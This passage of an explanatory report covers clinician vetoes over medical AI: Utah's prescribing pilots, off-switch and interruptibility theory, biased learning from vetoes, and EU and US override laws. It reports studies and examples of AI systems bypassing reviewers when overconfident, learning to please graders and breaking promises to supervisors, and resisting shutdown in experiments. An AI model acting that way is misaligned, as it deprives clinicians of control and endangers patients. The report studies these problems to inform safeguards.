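Fixed rules like these still apply when physician review moves from before release to after it, so they preserve part of the veto in every phase. The memorandum proposes no such rule for lisinopril.

### Where the Doctronic pilot stands

The state has since slowed the move to phase 2. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, under the revised contract each group of medications advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the state has approved the move. The page doesn't define the groups, but the original drug list has nine classes. If those are the groups, moving the whole list out of phase 1 would take 2,250 prescriptions.

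This is an improvement because allergy drugs could stop being subject to a physician's veto while blood thinners remain under it. If physicians found no errors in 250 renewals from one group, the group's error rate would probably be below about 1.2%. The state has also removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and a headache medicine containing butalbital from the list.

In July, Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills, but the state's page lists no group that has done so. The 12-month term ended in October 2026. The contract allowed Doctronic to request one extension of up to a year, at least 30 days before the term ended. According to the state's page, renewal is not automatic, and the office decides whether the pilot continues. The page doesn't include a decision, and it is unclear whether the office has made one.

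Doctronic's 12-month term began when the parties signed, more than two months before the January launch, so the software was live for less than ten months of it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's later agreement with Nolla Health, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), avoids this by starting the 12 months only once customers can use the software and the company has notified the state.

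### First prescriptions for acne

Nolla's software is allowed to start a treatment, while Doctronic's is not. Adults in Utah can use Nolla's app to get a first prescription for acne cream or gel without seeing a doctor. Physicians with a veto have more potential problems to catch in first prescriptions than in renewals, because with a renewal a clinician has already chosen the drug and the patient has usually tolerated it.

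The state has compensated by setting narrower limits. Nolla's software can prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, and it must block or escalate requests from anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. It uses photographs of the patient's face and the patient's answers to choose from treatments approved in advance. These limits make a bad prescription less likely than a long drug list would, though the pregnancy rule works only if the patient knows about the pregnancy and reports it.

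ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software prescribes on its own and a physician reviews the prescriptions daily. After that, physicians review a sample every week. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

The state describes stricter rules for the start of such pilots. Two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage, so either can veto it. To move to the next stage, the software must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and must never have missed a case that its fixed rules should have stopped. The two accounts also differ on whether the later reviews are daily, weekly or monthly.

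Doctronic's 91% score would have failed a 95% test and its 97% score would have passed, so the agreement has to specify which physicians' judgments count. Software that falls short of the standard can also pass a small test by chance. If physicians truly agreed with the software 93% of the time, it would still score 95% or better on 100 patients about 29% of the time. Clinicians agree with more than 96% of Nolla's recommendations, according to the company.

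The newer pilots also have a predefined way to take authority back. The company must report a severe adverse event or critical failure to the state within 24 hours. The report immediately pauses autonomous prescribing, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. The revocation is partial, with physician review as a fallback so that patients can still get treatment during the investigation. This process works only if somebody recognizes the event and connects it to the software, which may take much longer than 24 hours when the patient never sees a physician.

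Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported on October 5 that Utah was bringing in outside evaluators for its new pilots, to supplement review by the company's own physicians. Auditing firms and academic health organizations are to read de-identified decision logs and try to make the safeguards fail. They can check whether the company's physicians are vetoing the right prescriptions, but can't veto any themselves. The medical board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the state before approval, so its members no longer have to learn of a pilot after its launch.

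Two other new pilots, August AI's prescription refills and Expect Fitness's exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy, had not begun by October 8.

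## How does being overruled affect a system that learns?

Engineers at a company like Doctronic can change their software after physicians disagree with it. A system that learns from experience can also change without an engineer deciding what the disagreement meant, because it adjusts its choices to raise a score, usually called reward. A veto affects the score by blocking an action that might have earned reward. Depending on how the training treats vetoes, the system may learn to propose better treatments, to avoid whatever leads to an interruption, or to write proposals that reviewers find hard to refuse.

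### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when a machine would have a reason to leave its own off switch working. In the paper's model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, but it is unsure how much good the action would do.

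Suppose a treatment has a 60% chance of a benefit worth 10 points and a 40% chance of a harm worth −20. Doing nothing is worth 0. The other two choices are worth:

acting without asking = (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 20) = −2

deferring to a perfect clinician = 0.6 × 10 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never the worse choice for a robot, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both benefit and harm. Deferring helps because a perfectly rational clinician would allow only the beneficial treatments.

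Now suppose the clinician makes the wrong decision with probability e, which blocks some good treatments and lets through some bad ones:

deferring = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

If the clinician errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 4.6. Deferring remains the best choice until the error rate reaches about 43%, when doing nothing becomes better.

The result changes if the system assigns a 95% probability to the benefit. Acting is then worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so bypassing the reviewer has the higher expected value whenever the reviewer errs more than about 9.5% of the time. At 99%, that threshold falls to about 2%. Many reviewers would exceed both thresholds, since physicians in the CORA study gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them.

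The 95% is only the system's estimate. Suppose the true chance of benefit is still 60% and the clinician errs 10% of the time. The system calculates a value of 8.5 for acting and 8.45 for deferring, so it bypasses the clinician. At the true 60%, acting is worth −2 and deferring 4.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

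Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, distinguishes asking a human from deferring to one. If the system is 95% sure of a treatment and a clinician who errs 10% of the time rejects it, the system's confidence falls to about 68%. Acting is still worth slightly more than doing nothing at that level, so a system free to choose again after hearing the answer would go ahead, and the veto would only be advice.

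Whether the system defers to a veto should therefore not depend on its own calculation. A gate outside the model, like one that can enforce a revocation, blocks a vetoed treatment no matter how confident the model is.

### Should a machine ever disobey?

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives another reason for a fixed rule: programmers make mistakes. In Carey's example, the machine has a 10% chance of having an error in its reward function, and in half of those cases the error loses 50 points. Correct operation scores at most 2 points, so the machine does harm on average whatever the human orders. Hard-coding it to shut down on command raises the achievable average to 0.9 points, even though the error is still there. The benefit disappears if the machine can find a way around the shutdown button.

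*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes that a system rank obeying a stop command and keeping the stop switch usable strictly above its task. No expected benefit to a patient could outweigh a veto. The proposal also treats accepting correction and doing good as separate properties, so a system could obey every veto and still offer poor treatment.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) makes a case for some disobedience by proving that blind obedience is best only if the human is rational. Otherwise, the human's mistakes limit what the robot can achieve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

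A system's reason to defer to a human depends on the human's information as well as the human's judgment. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an ideal machine defers to a human who has more information than it does and never to one who has less. By that logic, the transplant algorithm daGOAT might have little reason to defer to physicians, who weigh far fewer facts, even though they sometimes notice things it doesn't track. When each side has information the other lacks, simple attempts to encourage deference can backfire.

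Vetoes have the drawbacks described above, but a hospital can reduce them without letting the system choose when to obey. If the hospital finds from its records that reviewers mostly block good proposals for a low-risk drug, it can end advance review for that drug and restore it later if necessary. A system that bypasses its reviewer is also deciding that review isn't needed, but nobody checks the estimate behind that decision.

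Designers could instead make the system less sure of itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is imperfect, a machine will leave its off-switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. The 95% example shows that some uncertainty may not be enough, and adding more than the evidence justifies makes the system less useful. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that technical solutions to that problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance. An external gate probably reduces performance less, since it doesn't change which treatment the model chooses, but patients still miss the good treatments that reviewers wrongly block.

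### When interruptions distort learning

Interruptions may change the habits of a system that learns over thousands of decisions, even if it never calculates whether to obey. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing on those trips. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner still considers carrying boxes more important.

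Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of an action from its immediate reward and from what comes next. Leaving out the usual discount for later rewards, they use:

Q-learning: reward now + value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward now + value of the next action actually taken

Suppose a program is learning to reduce a patient's ventilator support in two steps. Completing both steps is worth 10, returning to full support after the first is worth 2, and leaving the settings alone is worth 7. The night shift is short-staffed, so a nurse halts half the attempts after the first step.

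| Method | Estimated value of the first step | What the program learns |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | Start reducing support |
| Sarsa | (10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6 | Leave the settings alone |

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that Q-learning tolerates the interruptions because it behaves as if it will always act optimally in the future. Sarsa, however, counts the nurse's action as part of its own behavior. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by changing Sarsa slightly so that, after an interruption, it learns from an action it would have chosen itself instead of the one the human imposed.

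Orseau and Armstrong's mathematical guarantee requires the program to keep exploring, so the stop command can't work every time early in training. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the theory to several agents learning at once, has the same requirement. Under one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, with its constant at the maximum, the command would fail 10% of the time on the program's 100th visit to a given situation and 1% on its 10,000th. A smaller constant means fewer failures but less exploration. No hospital should accept a ventilator with a stop button that sometimes fails, so a program like this would have to explore in simulation. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether policy-search methods, which include the usual reinforcement learning for language models, can easily be made safe in this sense.

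Their theory assumes that the reward is already correct, so the system has nothing to learn about the task from an interruption. That assumption fits the ventilator example, where the nurse interrupted the program because of staffing. If the nurse had interrupted it because patients were struggling to breathe, a program that ignored the interruptions would lose important evidence. The off-switch game assumes the opposite, that a veto carries information about the action. Hospital vetoes include both kinds, so a hospital that trains a system on them needs to record the reason for each one.

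### The outcomes that nobody sees

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted cases from the training data, though simple, can also introduce bias. In a hospital, the bias arises because a vetoed treatment is never given, so nobody learns whether it would have harmed the patient.

Suppose an agent proposes a higher dose of a drug for 1,000 patients. Clinicians veto 200 of the proposals, partly because of things they notice at the bedside but don't record.

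| Patients | Proposed | Vetoed | Went ahead | Harmed | Would have been harmed with no vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy kidneys | 800 | 50 | 750 | 15 (2%) | 16 (2%) |
| Kidney disease | 200 | 150 | 50 | 2 (4%) | 40 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 17 (2.1%) | 56 (5.6%) |

The hospital never sees the last column. A model retrained on the 800 accepted cases would learn that kidney disease doubles the risk, when the true increase is tenfold. The better the clinicians are at choosing whom to protect, the safer the dose appears. If the hospital then relaxed its review because of the low rate of harm, the injuries that clinicians had been preventing would start to occur.

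Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes a severe example in predicting recovery after cardiac arrest. If doctors expect no recovery and withdraw life support, nobody can learn whether the patient would have recovered. A model trained on such records may repeat the doctors' pessimism.

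One correction gives more weight to the kinds of patients whose outcomes are often missing. In the table, a quarter of the patients with kidney disease received the dose, so each would count four times. But the harm rate would still be 4% (8 of 200), because the clinicians had picked the safest patients for reasons not in the record. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) describes the same problem with alerts that advise doctors against ordering laboratory tests, and suggests making the selection partly random. That may be acceptable for a routine blood test, but no hospital could let a random share of vetoed overdoses go ahead.

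Comparing reviewers is more practical. If a strict reviewer and a lenient one see similar patients, the outcomes of the extra treatments the lenient reviewer approves indicate what the strict reviewer is preventing. This comparison provides no evidence about treatments that both reviewers veto.

### What a veto should teach

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the company Altitude, sorts overrides by cause. A clinician may know something that isn't in the record, reach a different conclusion from the same facts, lack time, follow a local protocol, or lack the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation. Only a different conclusion from the same facts is direct evidence that the recommendation was wrong.

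Suppose software correctly recommends a heart-failure drug, but 35 of 50 primary care clinicians override it because they are unsure how to start the drug safely. A system that counts votes will stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias and propose giving more weight to clinicians with more skill in the relevant area. If the other 15 clinicians are the skilled ones and their votes count double, the overrides still prevail by 35 to 30. If their votes count triple, the system keeps recommending the drug, by 45 to 35.

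The method estimates a clinician's skill partly from how well the model predicts that clinician's decisions. A good doctor who often overrules a bad model may therefore look unskilled, and the model would then learn less from that doctor's vetoes. Singh and colleagues recognize this circularity and would check the trained model against patients' outcomes. That check needs careful causal analysis, because patients whose doctors overruled the model may have been sicker to begin with.

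An error of this kind can also be hard to detect, because once the software stops making a recommendation, nobody can override it, and the override rate falls. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally bringing back suppressed recommendations to test them, and comparing the software's output with clinical guidelines. A hospital should therefore track what its software has stopped recommending as well as what clinicians reject.

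### Learning to please the reviewer

If a company avoids these difficulties by rewarding the system whenever a reviewer approves its proposal, it rewards proposals for looking good to the reviewer. Suppose an agent can justify the same lisinopril renewal with a note that mentions a missing potassium test or a note that omits this fact. If reviewers approve 70% of the first kind and 95% of the second, training on approval favors omitting the missing test, although the prescription is no safer.

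Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether training can make a model follow its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, against the wishes of its developers or users. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained the other on documents that swapped these two preferences.

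In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but needed that tool to finish a coding task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
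| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In separate tests of coding style, the models also sided with the grader more often as training went on, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The later versions had therefore probably not just become more responsive to documents in general.

The late version looked honest when its training documents said that honesty would be rewarded. A medical agent with the same tendency could earn high approval ratings during review and behave differently once review became rare. Later phases of Utah's pilots check only a sample of prescriptions, so the software should have no way to detect which cases are in the sample. It would also help to keep some reviewers' judgments out of training and use them to test the system.

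### Which effects have appeared in medical systems?

Outcomes are missing from real medical records, and the cardiac arrest example concerns real decisions about patients. The evidence on laboratory alerts comes from a simulated deployment. As evidence of suppression bias, Singh and colleagues report that recommendations gradually disappeared in a live deployment because the clinicians overriding them lacked the skill to carry them out. They give no figures, and tests of their framework are still under way.

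These studies did not test the other effects in medicine. The off-switch game and safe interruptibility are mathematical results about idealized agents, and Højmark and colleagues tested models on coding and related tasks, without patients or clinical reviewers.

Outside medicine, some language models have avoided shutdown in experiments. Thorstad describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved math problems after a warning that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to comply cut the rate to 0% and 2% for two of them, but only to 72% for the third, Grok 4. Another team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, which suggests that unclear instructions caused much of it.

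A hospital could run a similar test on a clinical agent using invented patients. It would give the agent each case twice, once with a notice that a physician will review every order and once with a notice that nobody will, and then compare the orders.

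## Which laws require that clinicians can stop or overrule an AI system?

In early December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law in force that requires medical AI systems to have a working stop control. The EU has enacted one, but it won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. The main laws and proposals are:

| Law or proposal | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
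| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Makes companies provide a way to override and stop high-risk systems, and makes hospitals appoint people who can use it | Enacted; applies to medical devices from August 2028 |
| US device law | Exempts some software whose advice a clinician can check | In force |
| State laws such as California's SB 1120 | Reserve certain decisions, mainly insurance denials, for clinicians | In force |
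| Right to Override Act (S. 2997) | Would protect clinicians who reject an AI output | Bill in the US Senate |
| Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238) | Would let some AI systems qualify as prescribers | Bill in the US House |
| AI Medical Services Act | Would license AI services as healthcare providers | Model text for state legislatures |

### What the EU requires of the manufacturer

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places strict duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

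- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The "safe state" requirement matters for treatments that are dangerous to stop. For example, an insulin pump whose stop button simply cut off all insulin might not comply.

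Article 14 sets no time limit for a stop, so it doesn't settle whether a hospital agent may keep acting for half an hour until its sub-agents' access tokens expire. It also doesn't require a person to approve each action, so software could still renew prescriptions on its own if somebody could intervene. The right to "reverse" an output is of little use once the patient has taken the tablets.

The provision on automation bias is even weaker, because knowing about the bias doesn't remove it. In the Pakistani trial, flawed advice misled even physicians who had AI training.

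Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, but they are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, lists this delay as one of its reasons for changing the timetable.

### What the EU requires of the hospital

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organization that uses the system, such as a hospital. Its central requirement is that the hospital assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026). The hospital must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs.

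Authority and support are the difficult requirements. A nurse who has to wake a physician before rejecting a recommendation may have the competence to oversee the system but not the authority. A physician with 18 seconds for each order has the authority, but that little time probably doesn't count as support. The Act doesn't define either word, so regulators and courts may have to decide what they mean.

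Article 26 also requires a hospital to suspend its use of a system and inform the provider and the authorities if the hospital has reason to think the system poses a risk even when staff use it as instructed.

For a service that patients use directly, the same company may be both provider and deployer. That company would then have to appoint competent people to oversee its own software, as Doctronic does in practice with its physicians in Utah.

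Violating the Act can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for it. Their guide classes appointment scheduling as minimal risk, which carries no specific legal requirements. That classification is usually right, but in Liu and Liu's warfarin example, the harm began when an agent rescheduled a blood test.

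### When the duties begin for medical devices

The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They delayed the high-risk duties by a year, to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices. Stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education must comply from December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The December 2027 date also applies to software for triaging emergency patients, which the Act lists separately. Older advice to hospitals may be out of date, as Dennstädt and colleagues' guide, published in June, still gives August 2026.

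A medical device counts as high-risk if AI is the product itself or a safety component, and the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires an outside body to check the device before sale. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* notes that this includes the vast majority of AI devices. The exceptions are mostly simple products that their makers may certify themselves.

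Article 111 exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A hospital could therefore still be using a system without an Article 14 stop control in 2030, and a manufacturer might avoid a useful redesign to keep its system exempt.

The AI Act will apply alongside the MDR. The MDR requires manufacturers to control risks, and a device that delivers drugs or energy must be able to prevent or warn of dangerous amounts. But the MDR has no general rule that a person must be able to override a device's decisions. The amendments let the European Commission limit an AI Act duty where the MDR gives equivalent protection. The Commission probably could not use this power to limit Article 14 unless the MDR gained a similar override rule.

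Until 2028, EU data protection law gives patients some protection. It restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. Where it allows such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, it gives the person a right to human intervention. This right belongs to the patient and doesn't give clinicians the power to stop an AI system.

### The duties may never reach medical devices

A second reform could remove these duties before they take effect. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving the MDR from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. Devices under Section B would still be classified as high-risk, but the high-risk requirements would not apply to them unless the Commission later adopted specific ones, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*.

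Parliament tried to make the same change through the Omnibus, but it was rejected in the final compromise. The Commission's separate proposal is still pending. Parliament's health committee has kept most of it, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, and the full Parliament is due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The member states must also agree.

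Manufacturers want a single set of rules. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, argues in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that companies need legal certainty, that the bodies checking devices need clear criteria, and that useful products will reach patients only if the system is efficient. These concerns are reasonable because a second set of requirements could delay a good device without making it safer.

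The duplication may be smaller than it sounds. Team-NB, which represents the bodies that carry out these assessments, notes in *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that one integrated assessment covers both laws. It also warns that its members may need a new official designation under the AI Act, which could cause a bottleneck.

Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a campaign paper against the earlier attempt, argues that copying the AI Act's requirements into the MDR would not close the gap. Article 26 provides the strongest support for this view. Because the MDR mainly regulates manufacturers, a rule that devices must have a stop control would fit there better than a rule that hospitals must give nurses the authority and support to use it. If the move goes ahead, the hospital's duties are the most likely to disappear.

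### American device law and advice that a clinician can check

The United States has no counterpart to Article 14. Its device law is relevant because it treats software differently depending on whether a clinician can check the software's reasoning. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or sensor.
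2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional or makes recommendations to one.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Suppose a program shows a doctor last month's high potassium result, cites the relevant guideline and suggests reconsidering lisinopril. The doctor can check all of this, so the program may be exempt from FDA review. If the program renews the prescription itself, there is no recommendation for a professional to review, and the exemption doesn't apply. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify either.

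The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, nonbinding guidance from January 2026. It recommends that the software describe its inputs, logic and supporting evidence in plain language and point out missing data. The agency also relaxed its earlier position on software that gives a single recommendation. It doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold.

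The argument for the exemption is that a doctor who can check the advice remains responsible for the decision, much as with a textbook, which doesn't need FDA approval. But the exemption depends on whether clinicians *can* review the advice, and no rule ensures that they do. Even when they do, they may accept a wrong answer, as some physicians did in the CORA study. For exempt software, the clinician's imperfect veto may be the main safeguard.

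Software is not illegal just because it acts alone. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which detects eye disease caused by diabetes without a clinician interpreting the image. If software counts as a medical device, the FDA can demand evidence of safety before it is sold, and the agency's closed-loop guidance recommends fallback modes for devices that adjust treatment. But the FDA chooses when to enforce the law, and it has signaled that it won't intervene in Doctronic's pilot.

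### The Right to Override Act

The *Right to Override Act*, U.S. Senate bill S. 2997, addresses the worry that doctors may get a poor performance review for rejecting an AI's advice, even if they are free in principle to do so. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on October 9, 2025, and it went to the Senate's health committee. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

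The bill defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" the output of an AI decision support system. Employers that use such systems would have to let health professionals override an output "in a timely manner" when they judge that doing so is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. The bill sets no specific time limit. It covers physicians, nurses, home health aides and the staff who decide insurance claims, but only when they act within their scope of practice.

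Employers would also have to train staff on when and how to override an AI system, and set up an AI committee with at least as many non-managers as managers. The committee would include any union that represents the staff and meet at least once a quarter.

An employer could not punish someone for a permitted override. The ban would cover dismissal and demotion, as well as subtler penalties such as a worse schedule, a bad evaluation or the loss of the right to admit patients to a hospital. The Department of Labor could fine a violator up to $76,987, or up to $769,870 for each repeat violation. Employees could also sue, and a court could award $5,000 to $20,000 for each act of retaliation over an override, on top of other damages. Employers could not force these cases into private arbitration.

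An employer's policy would have to prohibit sharing data on how often an identifiable professional follows or rejects the AI. There are exceptions for informing a patient about a decision in their care and for legal proceedings, including malpractice cases. The hospital could still review the AI's performance.

The ban would protect doctors from being ranked by how often they disagree with the software. However, the same kind of data shows which reviewers approve everything. Suppose a hospital plants test errors and finds that one pharmacist stops 90% of them and another 30%. The second pharmacist needs help, but the bill could make it unlawful to give that figure to the person who runs the training. That would depend largely on what counts as "sharing", which the bill doesn't define.

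Employers could also object that overrides are often wrong, as they were in the CORA study. Because the bill relies on the professional's own judgment, a hospital might struggle to discipline a doctor who repeatedly rejects good advice. The doctor can still face a malpractice claim for care provided through an override. That protects patients to some extent, but clinicians may fear malpractice claims as well as discipline by their employers, and the bill removes only the threat of discipline.

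More importantly for AI agents, the bill protects disagreement with the software but does not itself require a technical way to stop it, and it puts no design duty on the manufacturer. A doctor could reject an agent's order without being punished, yet have no control that prevents the order from going out. An employer arguably cannot "allow" a timely override without providing such a control, but a court would have to accept that reading.

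Article 14 has the opposite gap. It requires the control but doesn't protect the person who uses it from an employer who objects. A clinician who works with an agent needs both the control and that protection.

The bill might also fail to cover people who receive an AI's decision from another organization, because its duties apply to employers that use AI decision support. For example, a pharmacist who holds a Doctronic renewal may work for a pharmacy that doesn't use the software.

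### Bills that would let AI prescribe

By contrast, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, H.R. 238, would let some AI systems prescribe drugs. Federal law requires that a prescription drug be prescribed by a practitioner licensed by law to administer it. Under the bill, an AI system would count as such a practitioner if a state authorizes it to prescribe the drug and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorized the system.

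The state and the FDA could therefore each refuse permission for the whole system. The bill doesn't provide a veto over individual prescriptions, although a state could add one as a condition. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, and it too will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January. Utah's renewal pilot doesn't depend on the bill, because a Doctronic physician remains the listed prescriber.

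The Cicero Institute's *The AI Medical Services Act*, a model bill from a policy group in Texas, is far more detailed. It would license companies that offer AI medical services as a new kind of provider. Under a supervised license, a human "retains the ability to intervene". Under a fully autonomous license, the AI could diagnose and treat without a human supervising each case. Under either license, the AI could prescribe any drug within its approved scope except controlled substances such as opioids.

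Cicero's best argument is that the present system also harms people. Patients already wait too long for care, rural hospitals are closing, and people will use AI for medical advice whether or not legislators approve. A license would at least bring these services under professional standards, with insurance, audits and someone to hold responsible. The AI would have to perform as well as a reasonably careful human clinician before receiving a fully autonomous license.

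A new state board could suspend or revoke a company's license by an ordinary majority. Each company would need a plan for a suspension or revocation, including how to transfer patients' data to another custodian within 72 hours. This requirement is sensible, and many revocation schemes lack it.

Restricting AI services in general would be harder. Any rule that materially narrowed what they may do would need eight votes, two-thirds of the 11-member board, plus written findings that it is the least restrictive way to address a proven risk. Four members could block a restriction, and the board has four seats for experts in fields such as technology, engineering and patient safety. Other licensing boards, such as a state's medical board, could not restrict the use of a licensed AI service.

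The board would also have to decide on most applications within 90 days of their completion. If it missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional license, valid for up to 90 days, after swearing that it met the minimum requirements. Cicero would thus treat the regulator's silence as approval, which Utah's draft bill rejects for clinicians. A deadline prevents officials from blocking a service by doing nothing, but an understaffed board might miss it and so license a service without deciding on its application.

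Many physicians oppose letting AI replace a physician in prescribing. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), a resolution submitted to a section of the American Medical Association in March, calls for model laws against it. Under the association's existing policy, a qualified human should, with few exceptions, be able to intervene or override the AI in medical decisions. The riskier the decision, the earlier in the patient's care the human should be involved.

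The policy defines a qualified human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. This is a good test of whether the reviewer can recognize an error, but it would exclude bedside nurses and pharmacists, and it doesn't help patients who cannot get an appointment. Cicero and the association disagree mainly about what happens to these patients when the law forbids AI from acting alone. Cicero assumes that they go without care or turn to an unregulated chatbot, while the association's policy works best if a physician is available.

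### Decisions that state laws reserve for clinicians

The clearest American rules in force concern health insurance. California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, allows insurers to use AI to help review treatment requests, but AI may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Only a physician or other licensed professional with the relevant competence may make that decision, and they must consider the patient's own history and circumstances.

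A Texas law, SB 815, similarly bars automated systems from making such denials, even in part. The Doctors Not AI Act, a bill in Congress, would create a national rule. Representative Tom Barrett, who helped introduce it, writes in *Protecting Patients From AI Insurance Denials* (2026) that insurers would also have to disclose when they use AI to review claims and show patients the information the AI produced.

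California's rule leaves AI free to approve requests. Treating approvals differently from denials makes sense because a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money. Insurers can argue that software decides faster and more consistently than tired reviewers, and letting it approve requests keeps much of that speed.

A law can require a human decision without ensuring that the person reviews the case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account. If the figures are right, doctors nominally made every decision but did not have time to read the patients' histories. Requiring reviewers to record what they examined would make it harder to comply with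 just a click.

Outside insurance, the laws are narrower. Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy, and a licensed professional must review and approve any AI-generated treatment plan. Violators face fines of up to $10,000. The law protects patients from unsupervised chatbot therapists, but it may also remove the only support that some of them can afford late at night.

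Some vetoes come from older laws that don't mention AI. A competent adult patient can generally refuse a treatment, whether a person or an AI prescribed it. Pharmacists have a professional duty to question a prescription that looks unsafe, including one renewed by an AI.

### Union contracts

Nurses have also won protections through collective bargaining. National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, has negotiated contract clauses that allow technology to support a nurse's clinical judgment but not replace it. The New York State Nurses Association obtained safeguards on AI in the contracts that ended its 2026 strike at large New York City hospitals.

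A general clause about judgment is weaker than an explicit right to override. An effective clause would state which outputs a nurse may reject, whether a physician must agree first, and what happens to the order in the meantime. It would also bar discipline for good-faith overrides. Hospitals can fairly object to giving each nurse complete freedom, since a shared treatment protocol can prevent individual errors. Allowing nurses to impose only a temporary hold would meet most of that objection.

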